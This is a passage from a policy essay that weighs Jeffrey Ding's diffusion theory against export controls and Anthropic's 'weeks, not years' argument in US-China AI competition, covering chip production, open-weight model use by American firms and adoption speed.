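This argument is weak for chatbots, because an employee needs only a phone to ask Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, to draft a letter, and the employer needs no cloud contract. Mobile payments spread through China in a similar way while its businesses were slow to digitize. Price is also a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023. China Innovation Watch estimates that running DeepSeek's V3.2 model at large scale costs about a twenty-fifth as much as running OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

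Agents are harder to assess. An agent that handles invoices must be able to read them and change the accounts, so a company with well-organized digital records can use it sooner. But agents can also write software and sort files, which is much of the work of modernizing a company. If they become good and cheap enough, a business could skip the years of preparation that cloud adoption used to indicate.

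Ding's most direct assessment of how well China uses AI came in his April 2025 interview with Wang. He said it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale. He also said that many Chinese companies still didn't use cloud computing, which he called "an enabling technology" for bringing some AI models into business processes. His point about cloud computing applies more to custom business systems than to chatbots.

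Ding argues that organizations will be slow to change even if AI agents improve quickly. His example is a team at OpenAI that built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and the engineers' main job became designing the agents' working environment and monitoring the results. Ding points out that the team had only three engineers, and he expects such changes to take a long time across a whole economy. But the team's small size is also a problem for his theory, because if three people with agents can do the work of a much larger group, a shortage of engineers should hold China back less than he predicts.

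Cloud adoption is therefore still a reasonable but imperfect sign of how ready companies are to build AI into their operations. It is a poor indicator of how many workers use AI, and a 2018 figure is weak evidence of either.

### American companies that run Chinese models

Counting users is even harder when the model comes from one country and the user from another. OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models, reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in weekly use, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter measured use in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. This is a success for Chinese developers, but it doesn't show that people in China are using more AI, because a programmer in Ohio who picks a Chinese model adds to the Chinese total.

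On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight AI. Its three main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and one model summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid any Chinese developer.

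This is American diffusion by Ding's definitions, because American engineers are adapting a foreign technology to improve American businesses. His theory predicts that most of the economic gain will go to the United States, much as it did when American students brought chemistry home from Germany. China also gains little from these two companies under the leading-sector account, since Alibaba earns no monopoly profit on a model that Airbnb downloads for free.

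The committee chairs consider the models a trap and compare them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes free distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that Chinese companies have already begun to charge for what they once gave away. It also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

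The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones, and can replace it without removing any equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months, which would be inconvenient for the company but not a national emergency. Hidden flaws are a more serious worry, because running a model on American servers keeps customer data away from China but doesn't make the model trustworthy.

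Ding's theory of diffusion doesn't cover these risks, but another of his theories does. He told the Senate committee that his diffusion argument was about economic growth and had less bearing on military power or control over supply chains. In "The Logic of Strategic Assets" (2021), Ding and Dafoe argue that governments should treat a technology as strategic when companies following their own interests won't do what is best for the country. One of their three examples is dependence on foreign suppliers. DoorDash considers what it would cost to switch its own models, but has no reason to consider what would happen if thousands of American companies had to switch in the same month.

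Free models also help companies in China. A travel company in Shanghai can download the same version of Qwen as Airbnb, so access to the model gives neither country an advantage. On Ding's theory, the country with more companies able to do what Airbnb's engineers did with it will gain more.

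## Whether the United States should favor adoption over racing

If the gains from AI go to the country with the most organizations able to use it, the US government should try to increase the number of those organizations. Ding has advised Washington to do this since at least 2023, and has also listed things it should worry about less. How good his advice is depends mostly on how soon China can replace American chips and how long AI takes to change a country's power.

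### What Ding would fund

In his Senate testimony, Ding asked for more support for community colleges, because he thought a wider base of people who can work with AI might matter at least as much as training the best experts. He also wanted technology centers and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from his book, wrote that the centers would offer testing and do applied research for industry. His example of a field service was the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal program whose specialists help companies adopt new technology. He also wanted the government to fully carry out the training programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking.

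He told the senators to "keep calm" about Chinese AI and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, for more balanced comparisons of the two countries. He complained that Washington usually responds to any strategic technology by spending more on research. In the essay, he objected to denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced technical fields and to restricting exports of the chips used to train large models, both of which were meant to stop leaks to China. ChinaPower's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he advised "running fast" over restricting China and asked for more places that train AI engineers.

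Neither the testimony nor the essay estimates how much these programs would cost or how much faster AI would spread because of them. Ding's history may explain why adoption matters, but it doesn't show that a visit from a government adviser will lead to adoption.

American policy since 2025 follows some of this advice. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on adoption and promises more AI training, but the administration's 2026 budget request proposed ending federal money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. The plan's full title begins "Winning the Race," and it calls for stricter enforcement of export controls. In December 2025, however, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a better chip than the rules then allowed, to approved Chinese customers. Defenders of such sales argued, much as Ding does, that cutting China off would help Huawei.

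### The argument against relying on export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ding objects because, in his theory, AI will change the balance of power only after most of an economy or an army uses it, and past general-purpose technologies took decades to spread that far. If AI takes ten years or more, the controls hold China back while the best models matter relatively little. They also encourage Chinese companies to make their own advanced chips and rearrange their supply chains so that later controls can't hurt them. The United States may therefore have used up its leverage by the time AI matters most.

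Ding argues that if AI doesn't "make its mark until after at least a decade," the drawbacks of the controls matter more and the benefits less. If AI makes its mark soon, the same argument gives little reason to oppose them.

Another problem with the argument is that adoption also requires chips. A model uses computing power every time it answers a question, so a country short of chips can't put AI into every office, even if it has a very good model. When users rushed to DeepSeek in early 2025, the company had outages and stopped accepting new customers. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a lack of computing capacity is a far more likely cause. Export controls might therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy, which is what matters in Ding's own theory.

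In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding also argues that cutting China off from AI is not feasible because no country has ever monopolized a foundational innovation. This is persuasive for ideas, which people can publish or carry abroad, but less so for chips, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones.

### How far Chinese chips have come

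In March 2025 Ding translated *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"* (Bao, 2025), an article from the Chinese outlet Leiphone that explains why chipmakers found it hard to run DeepSeek's full model. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight 96-gigabyte cards holds 768 gigabytes, which is barely enough. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 1,342 gigabytes and has to run across several servers. Nvidia has a fast link for this purpose, but Chinese companies relied on ordinary networking, which caused long delays. Even the Chinese cards launched in 2024 didn't directly support FP8, the compact number format that DeepSeek used in training.

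More than two years after the first controls, the leading Chinese chip companies were getting about 10 tokens a second when running a finished model on 16 or 32 cards. A person reading at normal speed needs about 20. The companies were aiming for 25, roughly a quarter of what Nvidia's H100 could do. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Sixteen months later, on June 30, 2026, Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released a larger model, LongCat-2.0. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan trained it entirely on a cluster of over 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding called it the first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips and corrected reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer,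 had already trained their latest models this way.

That is fast progress, and it supports Ding's worry, but the cluster was still small by American standards. CSIS reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running 200,000 H100s in Memphis by early 2025. People in the industry described Huawei's chips as "less than H100" and about two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference. If Meituan's chips were no better, its cluster had less than a quarter of the Memphis cluster's computing power more than a year later.

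China is catching up faster in the quality of its chips than in the number it can make. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's Ascend 910C is about three times slower on paper than Nvidia's B200, compared with a roughly tenfold gap between Chinese and Western chips in 2018. The difference may be a little larger in practice. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that his roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

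Quantity is the bigger problem. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls, but independent evidence also suggests that China's output is limited. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make phone chips with its newest process but would have to discard too many of the much larger chips that data centers need.

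It is harder to tell how much of China's progress the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports a correlation between the controls and faster Chinese chip production. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years before 2022. Both can be right, because the controls changed who would buy the chips. Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose a worse processor while Nvidia would sell them a better one. MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* reports that Beijing is now directing companies to buy Chinese chips and subsidizing electricity for data centers that do. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's purchases of tools for its own factories at over $9 billion.

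The export controls are probably speeding up China's chip industry, as Ding feared. But they would backfire only if China closed most of the gap before AI had its main effects. ASML's chief executive has said that the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines will leave China 10 to 15 years behind. If that is even roughly right, the controls wouldn't be a mistake even if those effects take a long time to arrive, because China would still have fewer and worse chips when they did.

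The controls don't account for the whole gap in computing power either. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories are also short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

### Allen's defense of the controls

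Gregory Allen, who wrote the March 2025 CSIS report, thinks DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about whether export controls can work, because the first version had a loophole. The 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia reduced only the connection speed and legally sold the resulting chips to China for a year. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on those chips. Washington closed the loophole in October 2023.

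Allen also disputes the popular argument that scarcity made Chinese laboratories more inventive. He writes that every AI company was already trying to get more out of its chips, and that DeepSeek's parent company was doing so before the controls existed. He thinks China might have been ahead by 2025 if it had had unlimited American chips. He adds that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one that China didn't get went to someone else, usually an American company. This matters for Ding's focus on adoption, because while chips are scarce, the controls give American businesses more computing power to adopt AI.

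CSIS argues that export controls can at best slow China down. To work, they have to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia, and Allen expects both to be extremely difficult. But he thinks the largest effects are still to come, as American companies build data centers ten or a hundred times more powerful.

By mid-2026 Huawei still wasn't a full alternative, but Chinese companies were getting around the controls in other ways. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This is legal because American law restricts selling the chips but not renting time on them. Asia Society found that China's most advanced training still relies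 largely on Nvidia-class hardware abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power in total.

Congress could forbid the rentals, as Anthropic wants. Ding's argument is stronger against a ban on them than against the original controls. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia depends on a supplier that Washington can influence, and if it loses access, it will have more reason to buy from Huawei.

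### "Weeks, not years"

Dario Amodei's case for export controls doesn't require AI to spread through the economy. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips, and only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them too. He wrote that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and because AI can help build better AI, they might be able to make their lead last.

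This is a serious challenge to Ding, because only AI companies need to adopt AI for the process to start, and they already have. Anthropic adds in its 2026 paper that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods and then better models to run the next experiments. It argues that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic also says that a government with a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting or finding flaws in software, can put it to use "in weeks, not years." Its best evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software flaws. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, without first having to retrain a workforce or rebuild a factory.

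Ding answers that people have been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. The record of this forecast supports him. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and in May 2026 Anthropic expected it by 2028, about two years away both times. Ding also says he confirmed that more than ten general-purpose technologies were adopted slowly. To support "weeks, not years," Anthropic cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies develop and test new weapons in weeks. Ding replies that there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

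Ding concedes that there is "some validity" to the fear that the Chinese government would have had first access to a model like Mythos if a Chinese company had built it, though he finds China's rules on reporting software flaws ambiguous. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He may be right, but that doesn't affect how quickly either side can use the model.

Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if self-improving AI speeds up both research and adoption. In response, he gives the example of an OpenAI team that had to reorganize itself around software-writing agents. One reader commented under the newsletter that Ding had dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI in all but one sentence, and called this "an analytical mistake." The reader has a point. OpenAI's experience suggests that ordinary companies will take time to change,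 but Amodei's argument depends on only a few laboratories changing, and their engineers are best able to do it.

### Fast progress and slow adoption

We can't judge how fast AI is improving from missed forecasts. The evaluator METR measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months in the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

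Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but it makes Anthropic's date look more plausible than Ding's joke about two years suggests. However, the tasks with the longest times have answers that a computer can check, and a hospital can't use a system that fails half the time for its billing.

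China's experience with DeepSeek in 2025 was something like a trial of how fast a capable model spreads. Early that year, there were many reports that Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military were using DeepSeek on "all-in-one machines," servers that came with the model installed. The boom ended within about four months, according to ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*. Some of the machines ran only weaker versions of DeepSeek, and buyers often couldn't update the software without new hardware. Many buyers had mainly wanted good publicity. Others gave up after finding they lacked the skills to maintain the system.

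Anthropic and Ding are partly talking about different things. An army can field a model in weeks but still need many years to use it well in every unit, a distinction Ding drew for the senators in 2023. For supply or communications, widespread use matters most, because one well-run depot isn't enough to win a war. For hacking, a small team with the best model could do great damage before the rest of its army learned to use it. Ding's history is therefore a good guide to military supply and communications but a poor one to hacking.

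Better AI could also speed up its own adoption. Many buyers abandoned those machines because they lacked the skills to maintain them, and an AI agent that could do the maintenance would solve that problem. But it wouldn't settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis or persuade a department head to give up half her staff. New companies can avoid some of these problems by organizing themselves around AI from the start, but they need time to displace old ones, and hospitals and armies face few such competitors. So AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but more slowly than its abilities improve. Its main economic effects could take at least a decade to arrive, but that is too uncertain to be the main reason for giving up the controls.

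If agents take over much of the work of adoption, countries will need fewer engineers and more chips. This would weaken Ding's case, because adoption would take less time than he expects and a shortage of chips would be a larger obstacle to it in China.

### Whether the country has to choose

Ding doesn't ask the government to abandon frontier research. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, he writes that better facilities for elite scientists would indirectly help AI to spread. Anthropic lists domestic adoption among four areas of competition, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. It ranks model quality first, whereas Ding would choose adoption. Anthropic's three policy proposals cover chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and include nothing for community colleges or small American businesses.

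The government could easily afford both. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and the programs Ding likes are cheap by comparison. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has cost the federal government about $175 million a year. The four big technology companies in Chan's testimony planned to spend that much every two and a half hours.

Adoption and racing conflict more over restrictions than over money. Turning away Chinese graduate students may slow the flow of knowledge to China, but it also leaves American companies and universities with fewer engineers. A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would reduce dependence on a rival, but companies like Airbnb and DoorDash would have to replace models that already work for them.

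On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing, and that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States has a large lead. Ding isn't convinced that a large lead is safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is high. That result is about the number of competitors, so it is weak evidence on whether a larger lead is safer. Ding also objects that tighter chip controls make Beijing less willing to cooperate, and that some plans for verifying an AI agreement would rely on devices built into the chips.
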